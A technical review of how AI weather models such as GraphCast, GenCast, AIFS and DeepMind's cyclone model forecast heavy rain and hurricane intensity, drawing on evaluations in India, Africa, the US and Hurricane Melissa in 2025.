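Luitel, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *GraphCast Skill and Systematic Biases in Indian Summer Monsoon Forecasts*, compared GraphCast's forecasts for June to September of 2021–2024 with IMERG, a NASA dataset that estimates rain from satellites. Averaged over the monsoon region, the forecasts were less than 0.4 mm a day too dry, but they underestimated heavy rain by about a third. The 95th percentile of daily rain, which a place exceeds on about six days each season, was 19.6 to 20.0 mm in GraphCast and 29.4 mm in IMERG. Days with close to 100 mm contributed noticeably to the season's total in IMERG but negligibly in GraphCast, even in forecasts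 made one day ahead.

The shortfall in forecast rain again stood out over mountains. Over the Western Ghats, the range along India's west coast, GraphCast's one-day forecasts put the peak in average seasonal rain 15–20% too low, and its three-day forecasts put it 25–30% too low. A model that correctly predicted the average of the possible outcomes each day would still get the seasonal average right, because that average includes dry days as well as wet ones. As in South Korea, smoothing over possible outcomes is therefore not enough to explain the missing mountain rain, and Luitel and colleagues point to the coarse grid. The size of the error is uncertain, though, because satellite estimates of rain are less reliable over mountains.

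Their paper also shows how easily errors in the reference data can mislead. In an earlier version of the analysis, a processing mistake cut the satellite rain by roughly half, which made GraphCast appear about 5 mm a day too wet over the core of the monsoon region. With the mistake corrected, GraphCast was about 1 mm a day too dry.

### Why rain is harder to learn than temperature

Luitel and colleagues found that GraphCast's temperatures closely followed daily changes, with a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 for regional averages. For rain, the regional correlation was 0.89 to 0.95, and the average at individual grid points was only about 0.6. The comparison somewhat favors temperature, because they checked it against ERA5, which GraphCast was trained on, and checked rain against satellite data. Still, rain is harder to learn, for several reasons.

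Rain amounts are very lopsided, whereas temperatures at one place in one month cluster around a typical value. Most six-hour periods have little or no rain, while a few have fifty times the average. Lee and colleagues trained their own rain network on the logarithm of the amounts, which makes them less lopsided. If squared error is the only training goal, this also lowers the forecasts. In the earlier valley example, with a 10% chance of 200 mm and a 90% chance of 10 mm, the best forecast falls from 29 mm to 13.5 mm when the error is measured in the logarithm. To counter this, Lee and colleagues added a second network that learned to tell real rain maps from generated ones, and they penalised maps that looked too smooth.

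The storms that bring the heaviest rain are often smaller than a grid cell and can be over in an hour or two. Most global AI models forecast in six-hour steps, and GenCast in twelve-hour steps. If 60 mm of rain falls in one hour, a city's drains may overflow, while the same amount spread over six hours may do little harm, but the six-hour total is 60 mm in both cases. Gupta and colleagues show a case from Kochi, in Kerala, in July 2024, where short bursts of extreme rain were not visible in six-hour totals.

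(Temperature can suffer from long steps too. During Delhi's heatwave of May 2022, AIFS's highest values were 5°C too low because the afternoon peak fell between two steps.)

### Learning from rain that a model produced

Observations keep ERA5's temperature, pressure and wind close to reality, but its rain is largely a forecast from its physics-based model, which uses approximate formulas for thunderstorms. Gupta and colleagues note that ERA5 uses no rainfall measurements from India. In South Korea, Lee and colleagues compared six-hour rainfall totals from ERA5 and radar with rain gauge measurements from the summer of 2024, and found that radar agreed with the gauges much better. They suspect that ERA5's coarse grid and thunderstorm formulas explain its poorer agreement.

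In India, GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast forecast rainfall amounts that were distributed much like those in ERA5, the reanalysis used to train them, and less like those measured by gauges.

A made-up flood shows how the losses add up. Suppose a gauge at the centre of a storm measures 150 mm.

1. The average over the 28 km grid cell is 100 mm, because the storm is small.
2. ERA5 has only 70 mm for that cell, because its model makes such storms too weak.
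3. The AI model forecasts 60 mm, because it smooths over several possible outcomes.

The forecast is only 10 mm too low when scored against ERA5, which is a good result for heavy rain. But it is 90 mm below the gauge reading and would never cross a warning threshold of 100 mm. An ensemble might recover the last 10 mm, but not the 30 mm missing from the training data.

GenCast's results in India hint that the training data matter a good deal. As an ensemble model, it should smooth very little, and Gupta and colleagues found that its temperature and wind fields keep about as much fine detail as ERA5's. But it still forecast too few days of heavy rain.

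Models trained on measured rain provide better evidence. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (2026) compares Laxmi, a model trained on satellite observations, with the IFS and with AIFS-CRPS, an ensemble version of ECMWF's AI model. The test covered ten storms that reached India between March 2024 and September 2025, at thresholds from 50 to 250 mm a day. At 250 mm, Laxmi gave the best forecast for five storms and the IFS for the other five. AIFS-CRPS was not competitive at any threshold, although training it on a probability score should have prevented most of the smoothing.

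The performance of Lee and colleagues' own network supports the same conclusion. The network was trained on three years of radar data to estimate rain from the weather in an HRES forecast, and it did best of all the models at both 25 and 50 mm in six hours. However, neither study changed the rain data alone. Lee and colleagues also changed the training method, so we can't tell from their result how much of the gain came from radar. An experiment as clean as the one on cyclones would involve training the same network twice, once on ERA5's rain and once on measurements.

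### Rain over Africa

AI models forecast rain well over much of Africa, according to a September 2026 comparison, even though ERA5's rain has known biases there too and there are few observations to correct the underlying model. The comparison, *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026), tested GraphCast, GenCast and the network behind WeatherNext 2 against the IFS ensemble for 2020 to 2025. It used three rainfall datasets that combine satellite and gauge data, because none is reliable enough by itself.

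The team first converted every model's forecasts into calibrated probabilities, using the method Gneiting and colleagues had used for fair comparisons. This time they fitted the probabilities on some years and scored them on others, so the results are closer to what a weather service could achieve. The median improvement over the IFS was about 5%. The AI models did better in wet regions, defined as places and months averaging at least 1 mm a day. Around Cameroon and Gabon, the gain from June to September exceeded 15% one day ahead but shrank to 2–5% at longer lead times.

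Nath and colleagues conclude that the IFS did better in dry highlands, where its finer grid represents the terrain more accurately. The evidence for this is weaker than for the wet regions. Across all dry areas, two of the three datasets showed almost no difference between the models, and the third has known faults in dry places. The AI models' advantage in wet areas did shrink with height, and it had mostly disappeared above 2,000 m. The AI models also did slightly worse than the IFS over the Ethiopian Highlands from June to September, but most of these differences could be due to chance.

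The statistical correction may have contributed to the highland result. The team pooled all the grid points in each climate zone and fitted one correction to them. If a model is too dry over one mountain range but about right elsewhere in the zone, a shared correction can't suit both areas. The team acknowledges that pooling is least suitable where the climate changes sharply over short distances, as in the Ethiopian Highlands.

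The African results measure something different from those in South Korea and India, so the two are compatible. The calibration removes any penalty for amounts that are always too low. The score also covers all rain, and ordinary wet days far outnumber floods. AI models can therefore beat the IFS on this test and still predict too little rain in the raw forecast of a flood.

Many African weather services can't afford to run a detailed physics-based model, so a cheap AI forecast that contains useful information is worth having. But they would need years of local rain measurements to turn its rainfall amounts into reliable probabilities, and Africa's network of rain gauges is sparse and shrinking.

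## Heavy rain in the United States and in atmospheric rivers: place and amount

A rain forecast can get the amount or the location wrong, and most scores mix the two errors. Loveday and Hertneky tried to separate them in *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (2025), using 32 months of measurements from US weather stations. They compared GraphCast with the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), a physics-based model that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs on a 3 km grid. A 3 km grid is fine enough to simulate individual thunderstorms, whereas a whole thunderstorm fits inside one of GraphCast's 28 km cells.

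The comparison covers 973 forecasts from each model, one a day from January 2022 to August 2024. It extends to 48 hours ahead, where HRRR's forecasts end. GraphCast started from the analyses of the Global Forecast System (GFS), NOAA's global physics-based model. The researchers counted a six-hour rainfall total as extreme if it exceeded the 99th percentile of ERA5's six-hour totals at that location. A year has 1,460 six-hour periods, so a typical place passes this threshold about 15 times a year, and most of these rainfalls presumably don't flood anyone. A second test used the 99.9th percentile, which a place passes once or twice a year.

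### The double penalty

Scoring a rain forecast gauge by gauge can penalize it twice for putting a storm in the wrong place, which meteorologists call the double penalty. Suppose a storm drops 60 mm on one town and leaves another town, 30 km away, dry. A detailed model forecasts the storm correctly but places it over the second town, so it has a miss at the first town and a false alarm at the second. A model that forecasts no rain has only the miss and gets the better score, although most forecasters would much rather know that a storm was coming.

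*Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* points out that the double penalty also applies in training, where it is one cause of smoothing.

Neighbourhood scoring reduces the double penalty by using all the grid points around a gauge. Loveday and Hertneky treat each of these points as an equally likely forecast for the gauge, like the members of an ensemble, and calculate the CRPS. If a fifth of the points around each town show 60 mm and the rest show none, the forecast gives each town a 20% chance of 60 mm.

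| Forecast and scoring method | Error at the wet town | Error at the dry town | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced storm, single points | 60 mm | 60 mm | 120 mm |
| No rain, either method | 60 mm | 0 mm | 60 mm |
| Misplaced storm, neighbourhood | 38.4 mm | 2.4 mm | 40.8 mm |

A forecast with a misplaced storm now scores better than a forecast of no rain, but only if the neighbourhood is large enough to reach the storm. The researchers used neighbourhoods of about 21 by 27 km and 63 by 81 km. The smaller one extends only 10 to 14 km from the gauge in each direction, so a forecast that put a compact storm 30 km out of place would still get the full double penalty.

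### GraphCast against HRRR

GraphCast forecast heavy rain far less often than the gauges recorded it, while HRRR's amounts had nearly the same distribution as the measurements. GraphCast's coarser grid explains part of the difference, but when Loveday and Hertneky averaged HRRR's rain over about the area of one GraphCast cell, heavy rain was still much more common in HRRR. They attribute part of GraphCast's bias to smoothing. GraphCast may also have learned some of the bias from its training data, ERA5, which is too dry over the United States. Forecasters therefore shouldn't compare GraphCast's raw amounts with a warning threshold or be reassured by a moderate forecast.

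The two models' scores depended heavily on the method.

| Scoring method | Rain of any amount | Rain above the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Single grid points | HRRR better for the first 24 hours, then mixed | GraphCast better at every lead time |
| Equal areas | HRRR better at every lead time | HRRR better at short lead times only |
| Equal areas, recalibrated | HRRR better at short lead times; later, only over the smaller area | HRRR better at 6 hours; no clear difference over the larger area from 24 hours |

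At single points, GraphCast had the better score on extremes even though it seldom forecast any. The score was the threshold-weighted CRPS, which for a single forecast is the absolute error above the threshold. If a model always gets the amount of heavy rain right but sometimes gets the place wrong, each hit removes as much error as each false alarm adds. It therefore beats a model that never forecasts heavy rain only if more than half of its heavy forecasts come true at the exact gauge.

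*West-WRF AI 2-km* (Rouzegari, Afzali Gorooh and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI and two physics-based models against 526 gauges, mainly in California and Nevada, over three winters. One day ahead, 51% to 55% of the models' heavy-rain forecasts were false alarms, even though the threshold for heavy rain was only the 95th percentile. GraphCast's better score at single points is therefore of very little use to a forecaster judging whether the model can give notice of a flood. That score matters more to people who accept an app's forecast for their own street without question.

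Over equal areas, HRRR did better on extremes only at short lead times. At the 99.9th percentile, its advantage was statistically significant only at six hours ahead, over the larger area. Loveday and Hertneky suggest that HRRR benefits from the radar data in its starting state, though they didn't test this. A forecaster would do better with HRRR for a warning about this evening, as long as they read its map as a guide to what could happen somewhere in the district.

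The comparison over the smaller area somewhat favours HRRR, which has 63 grid points there and can represent a range of outcomes, while GraphCast has only one point. The larger area is a fairer test, with 567 points for HRRR and nine for GraphCast.

The ranking of AI and physics-based models can change with the scoring method, even when the AI model has a fine grid. Rouzegari and colleagues trained an AI model on a 2 km grid over the western United States and compared it with a physics-based regional model on a 3 km grid. Point by point, the AI model scored 17–40% better on the heaviest 2% of wet days. They also divided the region into squares about 50 km wide and compared the share of points with heavy rain in the forecast and the observations within each square. On this measure, called the fractions skill score, 1 is perfect. At the highest rain threshold two days ahead, the physics-based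 model scored 0.28 and the AI model 0.18.

*A Comparison of AI Weather Prediction and Numerical Weather Prediction Models* (Radford, Ebert-Uphoff and Stewart, 2025) reports a similar result from comparing GraphCast with GFS and ECMWF's IFS over the United States. GraphCast had the smaller typical error, but the physics-based models' scores improved more when forecasts were judged over wider neighbourhoods. GraphCast's areas of light rain were too large and its areas of heavy rain far too small.

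### What remains after recalibration

Loveday and Hertneky also recalibrated both models to imitate a forecaster who knows the models' usual errors. They replaced each forecast amount with the typical gauge reading for forecasts of that amount, whereas Gneiting and colleagues turned each forecast into probabilities.

After this correction, HRRR was still better six hours ahead at separating heavy-rain cases from others. From 24 hours onwards GraphCast was slightly ahead over the larger area, but the difference could be due to chance. (The version of *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* posted for journal review presented this as a slight advantage for GraphCast. The revised version no longer does.)

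So for tomorrow night's rain, a forecaster who knows GraphCast's bias may lose little by using it instead of HRRR, and HRRR has no forecast for the day after that. This result is encouraging for countries that can't afford a 3 km model, but it is somewhat optimistic because the researchers fitted the correction to the same measurements they scored it on. It also mostly concerns rain that comes about 15 times a year, which gives a forecaster plenty of cases to learn from, unlike a flood that comes once in 50 years.

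### Atmospheric rivers and a common set of test cases

Atmospheric rivers are long, narrow bands of air that carry water vapour from lower to higher latitudes. Rouzegari and colleagues describe them as typically about 2,000 km long and 400 to 800 km wide. They bring heavy rain when they meet mountains, and they supply much of the winter rain on the US west coast. AI models forecast large-scale weather patterns well, and atmospheric rivers are part of those patterns, so there is reason to expect the models to place the rain well.

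*Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) offers a standard way to test such expectations. Most earlier evaluations used either global averages or a few hand-picked storms. This open-source framework provides cases from 2020 to 2024 in five categories: heatwaves, severe freezes, outbreaks of severe thunderstorms, tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers. It checks forecasts against station measurements and storm reports where they exist, and otherwise against ERA5. The scores differ by hazard, and some are practical, such as how many days ahead a model first forecast a heatwave.

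To limit the forecaster's dilemma, the framework adds "marginal" days, with less extreme weather, for heat, cold and thunderstorms. On days with thunderstorm outbreaks, the AI models outlined the danger area better than HRES overall, but on marginal days they forecast too much risk. Testing only on outbreaks would have missed this fault. The framework has no marginal cases for atmospheric rivers or cyclones.

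Its test of atmospheric rivers measures the flow of water vapour, not rain. The AI models matched the area of the moist band better than HRES in almost all cases, but did less well on its position at landfall in Europe and Australia. Rain needs a separate test because a forecast can be right about the vapour but still get the rain wrong, as GraphCast's did over the Sobaek Mountains.

### Better placed rain, out to ten days

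*Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events* (Vicens-Miquel, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) compares AI and physics-based rain forecasts with IMERG satellite estimates. It covers 3,564 atmospheric rivers between April 2021 and December 2024, found with the framework and divided into 46,140 overlapping 24-hour periods. The AI models were GraphCast and the single-forecast version of AIFS, and the physics-based forecasts were GFS and the average of its ensemble, GEFS. "Heavy" here means above the local 95th percentile of 24-hour rain.

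| Measure | GraphCast and AIFS | GFS and the GEFS average |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with satellite rain, day 1 | Above 0.70 | Below about 0.13 |
| Same, day 10 | 0.27–0.29 | Below about 0.13 |
| Fractions skill score for heavy rain, day 1 | About 0.61 | 0.22–0.24 |
| Amount where heavy rain fell | Too much at first, about right on days 7–8, too little by day 10 | Too little throughout |

The AI models placed heavy rain better at every lead time in North America, Europe, and Australia and New Zealand. The differences were much smaller when the test was only whether it rained at all. In the individual storms the researchers show, GraphCast and AIFS kept the broad shape of the rain area but smoothed it, and no model consistently reproduced the local peaks.

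Both AI models forecast too little of the heaviest rain by day 10. Some of this shortfall would occur even with a perfect average forecast, as with the temperature records, because the measure covers only places where heavy rain fell. Misplaced rain adds to the shortfall, because a model that puts the right amount 200 km away forecasts too little where the rain fell.

### Why the size of the gap is doubtful

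Taken literally, the correlations mean that NOAA's forecasts one day ahead placed the rain less accurately than GraphCast's forecasts ten days ahead. That is hard to believe of an operational weather model, and nothing in the method obviously explains it.

The AI models started from ECMWF's analyses and the physics-based models from NOAA's. Better starting data would give the AI models some advantage, but Radford and colleagues found that GraphCast improved on GFS by a similar margin when it started from GFS's own analyses. Poorer starting data would also be unlikely to ruin a one-day forecast.

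A smooth forecast can have a higher correlation, as may have happened in South Korea. But the GEFS average should also be smooth, and it did no better than GFS.

The satellite data have a finer grid than the forecasts, so the team kept the highest satellite value within each forecast cell to preserve the peaks. This makes the observed rain heavier and patchier, which could lower every model's correlation. But all four forecasts were on the same 0.25-degree grid, so the effect should have been similar for each. Using the highest values should also have made all four look too dry, so it is rather puzzling too that the AI models forecast too much heavy rain on day 1.

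Other studies found much smaller gaps. In the western United States, Rouzegari and colleagues got correlations of 0.81 to 0.87 with rain gauges during the first 24 hours, for both physics-based and AI models. They tested different physics-based models and pooled all stations and dates, which raises the correlation because it includes the contrast between wet and dry spells. Vicens-Miquel and colleagues calculated the correlation within each storm area and then averaged the results, which is a stricter test. Even so, the difference in method seems unlikely to explain why the physics-based models fell from above 0.8 to below 0.13, especially as the AI models stayed above 0.70.

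The study of Laxmi, the AI model trained on satellite rain, also used IMERG as the truth. One day ahead, ECMWF's physics-based and AI ensembles had CRPS values within about 1% of each other.

GEFS does seem to be a weak baseline. *Where Is Weather Predictable and Which Models Get It Right?* (Puthiyaveettil, Beck and Ma, 2026) ranked AIFS first for daily rain and GEFS last overall among four global models. In the tropics, three days ahead, AIFS explained 3.3 times as much of the day-to-day variation in rain as GEFS did. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so the other study's correlations of 0.70 and 0.13 would give a ratio of about 29. The two studies measure correlation differently, one over time and the other across a storm area, but a ratio nine times as large needs an explanation.

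A mismatch in time or position between the NOAA forecasts and the satellite data could produce correlations this low. Vicens-Miquel and colleagues report no such fault, but they don't explain the figures either. Their narrow confidence intervals rule out bad luck with the choice of storms, but there could still be an error that affects every storm. It is reasonable to accept that GraphCast and AIFS place this kind of rain better than GFS and GEFS, because other studies also suggest this. The size of the margin isn't a sound basis for choosing a model until somebody has checked it.

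### What a flood warning needs, and what correction can repair

Flood warnings depend on forecasting both where rain will fall and how much. Rain runs off into the river basin where it falls, so a storm 30 km out of place may flood the next valley, and the warning can go to the wrong people even if the forecast amount is right. The amount determines whether the river overflows. The fractions skill scores for atmospheric rivers are little help in judging whether a forecast puts rain in the right basin, because Vicens-Miquel and colleagues calculated them over squares of 15 by 15 grid cells, up to about 400 km wide. An area that size can contain dozens of small river basins.

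Consistent errors in amount are easy to correct. If a model always forecasts half the real rain in the right valley, doubling its forecast fixes the error. The correction may have to vary with terrain and lead time. In atmospheric rivers, for example, the AI models went from too wet to too dry over ten days.

Correcting the forecast amount does not correct a storm's location. A weather service can instead express the uncertainty about place as probabilities, by counting the grid points in the surrounding area as neighbourhood scoring does. Suppose a model always forecasts the right amount but picks the wrong one of two valleys half the time. Warning both valleys catches every flood, with one false alarm for each. Warning only the valley in the forecast misses half of the floods and still produces one false alarm for each flood it catches.

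Correction also fails when the forecast no longer distinguishes dangerous storms from harmless ones. If a model forecasts 40 mm before both a 50 mm fall and a 150 mm fall, any rule that raises the forecast for the dangerous storm raises it equally for the harmless one. Recalibration can then give a reliable probability of a flood, but forecasters still can't tell from it which of the two storms is coming.

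Smoothing can leave a forecast's total rainfall about right but underestimate the intense rain that matters most, as it did for an atmospheric river that reached California on 31 December 2022. Four days ahead, an AI model with a 6 km grid forecast the region's average rain to within about 3%, but it blurred the storm's two centres of intense rain and made them too weak. Multiplying the forecast by a constant would have strengthened the centres but made the region as a whole too wet. Rouzegari and colleagues' 2 km model reproduced both centres, and its typical error was 28% smaller, even though its average for the region was almost 10% too high.

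## Hurricane intensity: Melissa and the 2025 season

A hurricane forecast mainly predicts the track of the storm's centre and the storm's intensity, usually given as its highest sustained wind. AI weather models predict tracks very well, but most underestimate the intensity of strong storms. One model, which Google DeepMind had trained on records of past cyclones as well as ordinary weather data, predicted both well in 2025. Its results help explain why the others fall short.

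### A core smaller than a grid cell

The winds that steer a cyclone extend over thousands of kilometres, so a 28 km grid represents them easily, but the strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around the eye. Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, had an eye only 19 km wide, smaller than a single grid cell.

If a hurricane's wind is 290 km/h at 14 km from the centre and weakens with the square root of distance, it falls to about 167 km/h at 42 km. A grid cell covering that stretch has an average wind of about 210 km/h, so the Category 5 hurricane appears as a Category 4. In the cell over the eye, winds from opposite directions largely cancel. A physics-based model on the same grid underestimates the peak wind even more, because it needs several cells to simulate any feature properly.

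Melissa's winds peaked at 306 km/h and its central pressure fell to 892 hPa, according to The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026). ECMWF's operational analyses use a newer model and a finer grid than ERA5. Magnusson and Prates report in *Hurricane Melissa* that these analyses were still wrong by about 60 hPa once the storm had strengthened, even though aircraft had measured it well. An error of that size would make 892 hPa appear as about 950 hPa, close to the 954 hPa Melissa had when it reached Cuba a day later as a Category 3 hurricane with winds of 185 km/h.

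ERA5 also makes cyclone winds too weak, and AI models trained on it can learn the same fault.

### Good tracks, weak winds

DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*, found that AI models were competitive on track but substantially underestimated intensity. Hurricane forecasters often combine several models into a consensus forecast, and adding the AI models did not improve the consensus forecast of intensity. DeMaria and colleagues also ran the AI models from NOAA's analyses and again from ECMWF's, for northern hemisphere storms in 2022 and 2023. Starting from ECMWF's analyses gave significantly better track forecasts but hardly improved the intensity forecasts. This suggests that the starting data weren't the main problem, though ECMWF's analyses can also show a storm's core as much too weak.

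In 2025, ECMWF's AIFS had smaller track errors than the US National Hurricane Center's (NHC) official forecasts but showed no skill at predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). ECMWF's physics-based model had little or no intensity skill either, so the problem isn't unique to AI models.

The newest evidence on AI ensembles comes from *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), which compared them with the IFS ensemble on 178 cyclones worldwide that reached hurricane strength. Each forecast began about 12 hours before the storm's first wind report and ran for 15 days. For the 125 storms of 2021–2023, the AI models were GenCast and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3, both trained only on ERA5. For the 53 storms of 2025, they were WeatherNext 2 and the operational GenCast, which had been trained further on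 HRES-fc0, the starting states of HRES.

The researchers scored the tracks by turning each ensemble's storm positions into a probability map, then checking how much probability the map assigned to the storm's actual location.

| Ensemble | Storms on which it beat the IFS ensemble | Members that produced the storm | Same, IFS ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast, 2021–2023 | 68% | 75% | 72% |
| FourCastNet 3, 2021–2023 | 58% | 74% | 72% |
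| GenCast (operational), 2025 | 78% | 78% | 66% |
| WeatherNext 2, 2025 | About 90% | 79% | 66% |

The second column covers only storms that enough ensemble members produced, 106 in the first period and 41 in the second. Based on the average scores for 2025, WeatherNext 2 typically gave the storm's true position about 2.5 times as much probability as the IFS ensemble did. Every case in the test had a cyclone, so the test can't show how often the models forecast storms that never formed.

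However, NOAA's physics-based ensemble had better track scores than the AI ensembles in *TCBench* (Gomez, McGraw and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with different models, seasons and scores.

Both AI ensembles in the 2025 test underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the IFS ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. Smoothing is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers took each member's highest wind before averaging, so differences in storm position between members didn't lower the average peak. The forecaster's dilemma doesn't explain the difference either, because the IFS ensemble was tested on the same storms.

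ERA5 is a more likely cause. Both AI ensembles were trained further on HRES-fc0, but their wind speeds remained closer to those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues suspect a lingering influence of the original training data, but they point out that the resemblance doesn't prove it.

The forecast storms were weak, but in both ensembles lower pressure went with stronger wind almost as reliably as in HRES-fc0 (rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84, compared with −0.88). This is a much looser test of consistency than the wind balance that broke down in the cyclone-removal experiment. Still, if a model's storms are in roughly the right order of strength, a correction could use that order to adjust their intensity.

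### A model that learned from storm records

DeepMind introduced its cyclone model in June 2025. The model is a variant of WeatherNext 2 and uses the same 28 km grid, according to the *WeatherNext Cyclones* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. DeepMind trained it on global weather history and 45 years of cyclone records, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). The cyclone records give a storm's position and highest wind directly, so the grid doesn't blur them.

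The NHC worked with DeepMind on the model and used it experimentally in 2025, according to the National Weather Service. After the season, *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's ensemble average with the official forecast and the physics-based models on the same set of Atlantic forecasts. HAFS-A is one of two versions of NOAA's high-resolution regional hurricane model. The baseline uses only a storm's recent behaviour and the history of past storms.

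| Atlantic, 2025 | Track error in km, 1 / 3 / 5 days ahead | Wind error in km/h, 1 / 3 / 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 58 / 151 / 312 | 17 / 27 / 38 |
| DeepMind average | 49 / 123 / 321 | 17 / 27 / 41 |
| HAFS-A | 84 / 198 / 334 | 20 / 30 / 40 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 70 / 190 / 323 | 27 / 55 / 65 |
| GFS | 85 / 238 / 671 | 24 / 48 / 60 |
| Baseline | 164 / 544 / 794 | 25 / 57 / 69 |

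Three days ahead, the track error of DeepMind's model was 18% smaller than the official forecast's, and its wind error was half that of ECMWF's physics-based model. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast reduces the baseline's error. Three-day wind skill was 53% for DeepMind's model, 48% for HAFS-A and about 5% for ECMWF's model. The NHC shifts each model's forecast to match the storm's observed position and strength at the start. This should help a model whose storms begin too weak, but ECMWF's model still improved little on the baseline.

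The 2025 season was hard to forecast. Three hurricanes reached Category 5, and the baseline's five-day wind errors were 90% larger than in the previous five years. The sample was also small, with only 59 five-day forecasts, and it excludes the first two storms because DeepMind's model wasn't yet available. The tie with the official forecast is hard to interpret because the forecasters were using DeepMind's output when they made their own forecasts.

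In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model gave the best track forecasts from two days ahead onwards, better than the official forecast. It was also the best single model for intensity up to two days ahead, but HAFS did better at longer lead times. At five days, the DeepMind model's wind error was 31 km/h, compared with 22 km/h for HAFS-A.

Preliminary figures for 2026 look similar. In the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September, DeepMind's model was about as accurate as the official intensity forecast, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The most accurate intensity forecasts came from HCCA, a consensus that weights models by past performance and corrects their usual errors.

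### Melissa, 21–28 October 2025

Melissa formed south of Haiti on 21 October. The winds steering it were weak, so the models' forecast tracks differed. The GFS track was too far east from the start, and both ECMWF ensembles, one AI and one physics-based, had the storm turning north too early.

The next day, the NHC forecast rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 56 km/h within 24 hours. Lowry (2025) notes in *Melissa Forecast to Rapidly Strengthen into a Major Hurricane this Weekend* that the NHC had never before done so three to four days ahead. By the morning of 23 October, the official forecast had Melissa reaching Category 4, which was stronger than DeepMind's average or the HCCA consensus. The strongest early forecasts came from HAFS, a physics-based model, and approached or reached Category 5.

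That afternoon Melissa was still a tropical storm with winds of 74 km/h. All 50 members of DeepMind's ensemble now predicted it would become a major hurricane (Category 3 or higher), according to the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025). The official forecast was for peak winds of 232 km/h, close to DeepMind's average, and some regional models still predicted stronger winds. DeepMind's track forecast was less steady. Its average had jumped since the morning from the northeastern side of the range of models to the southwestern side, while HAFS moved the other way.

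On 24 October the NHC predicted that Melissa would be a major hurricane over western Jamaica four days later, and its forecast position was off by only 20 km. By the following morning, about 40 of the 50 members of DeepMind's ensemble showed the storm reaching Category 5. The forecaster wrote in *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025) that the track was too uncertain to forecast Category 5 yet, and the official forecast peaked just below it, at 250 km/h. The forecaster gave weight to the tracks from DeepMind's model and AIFS, which took Melissa further west in the short term than HAFS and ECMWF's physics-based model did.

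The storm then strengthened faster than officially forecast. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 20* (2025) reports that Melissa's winds had reached 222 km/h by early on 26 October, a rise of 93 km/h in 24 hours. The previous morning's forecast had been for 185 km/h a few hours after that. Some members of the IFS ensemble had predicted the rapid intensification, though none had the pressure falling below 900 hPa. Magnusson and Prates found that ECMWF's AI ensemble missed the intensification altogether.

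Melissa became a Category 5 hurricane early on 27 October. Late that morning its winds were 269 km/h, and the official forecast in *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 25* (2025) predicted 259 km/h for the next morning, shortly before landfall. The winds were 296 km/h when the storm came ashore in southwestern Jamaica on 28 October. It killed 45 people in Jamaica and 95 across the region.

In *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, Reinhart, a senior specialist at the NHC, rates DeepMind's model as the best on Melissa's track, comparable to or slightly better than the official forecast. The official forecast had smaller intensity errors than every model up to four days ahead, and it gave Jamaica nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. The forecasters improved on the models by forecasting a stronger storm than most of them did when Melissa still looked weak.

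### What better storm data changed

ECMWF's AI ensemble missed Melissa's intensification even though it was trained on a proper score. DeepMind's cyclone model, which was also trained on storm records, did better. WeatherNext 2 is a closer comparison because it belongs to the same family as DeepMind's cyclone model and uses the same grid, yet its storms are too weak. Gomez and colleagues likewise found that models trained specifically for extreme events predicted intensity much better than models trained only on global weather.

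None of these comparisons changed only the training data, so they are weaker evidence than the cyclone-removal experiment. They also measure strength differently. The records contain one figure for the highest wind, whereas the tests on WeatherNext 2 looked for the highest value on a map. A model can learn to give the right figure without producing a realistic storm core on its map, so anyone who used the map to calculate storm surge or damage might still underestimate it.

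Even ordinary AI models seem to contain much of the information needed to forecast hurricane intensity. In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) applied a fairly simple correction to the output of AIFS Single. The corrected forecasts of highest wind and lowest pressure were competitive with the best operational forecasts from 12 hours to seven days ahead. Much of the weakness in AIFS's intensity forecasts therefore seems to come from how it represents strong storms, which a forecasting service can correct without a finer grid.

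Better records and corrections can address flawed data but can't supply missing examples. Melissa tied the Atlantic wind record that Hurricane Allen set in 1980, and Hurricanes Gilbert in 1988 and Wilma in 2005 had lower pressures, so DeepMind's model had comparable storms to learn from. The model's success with Melissa doesn't show how well it would forecast a cyclone stronger than any on record.

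### Rapid intensification is still hard

The Atlantic had 23 episodes of rapid intensification in 2025, accounting for about 10% of all forecasts. Official forecasts in 2023–2025 correctly predicted more episodes of rapid intensification than the models did and scored better on a measure that penalises false alarms, but they still tended to underestimate intensity. In 2025, official Atlantic wind forecasts made five days ahead were 16 km/h too low on average. Cangialosi and colleagues also report large errors during Hurricane Humberto's rapid intensification and forecasts that underestimated Hurricane Erick's strength before it struck Mexico.

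They give no separate result for DeepMind's model on rapid intensification, so its good seasonal average doesn't show whether it still underforecasts these episodes. Allen and colleagues report that their correction remains competitive with operational forecasts during rapid intensification, but those forecasts are often too low.

Forecasts can also overestimate intensity. Jerry, another 2025 storm, did not strengthen as much as the NHC had predicted. Melissa alone can't show whether DeepMind's ensemble is well calibrated.

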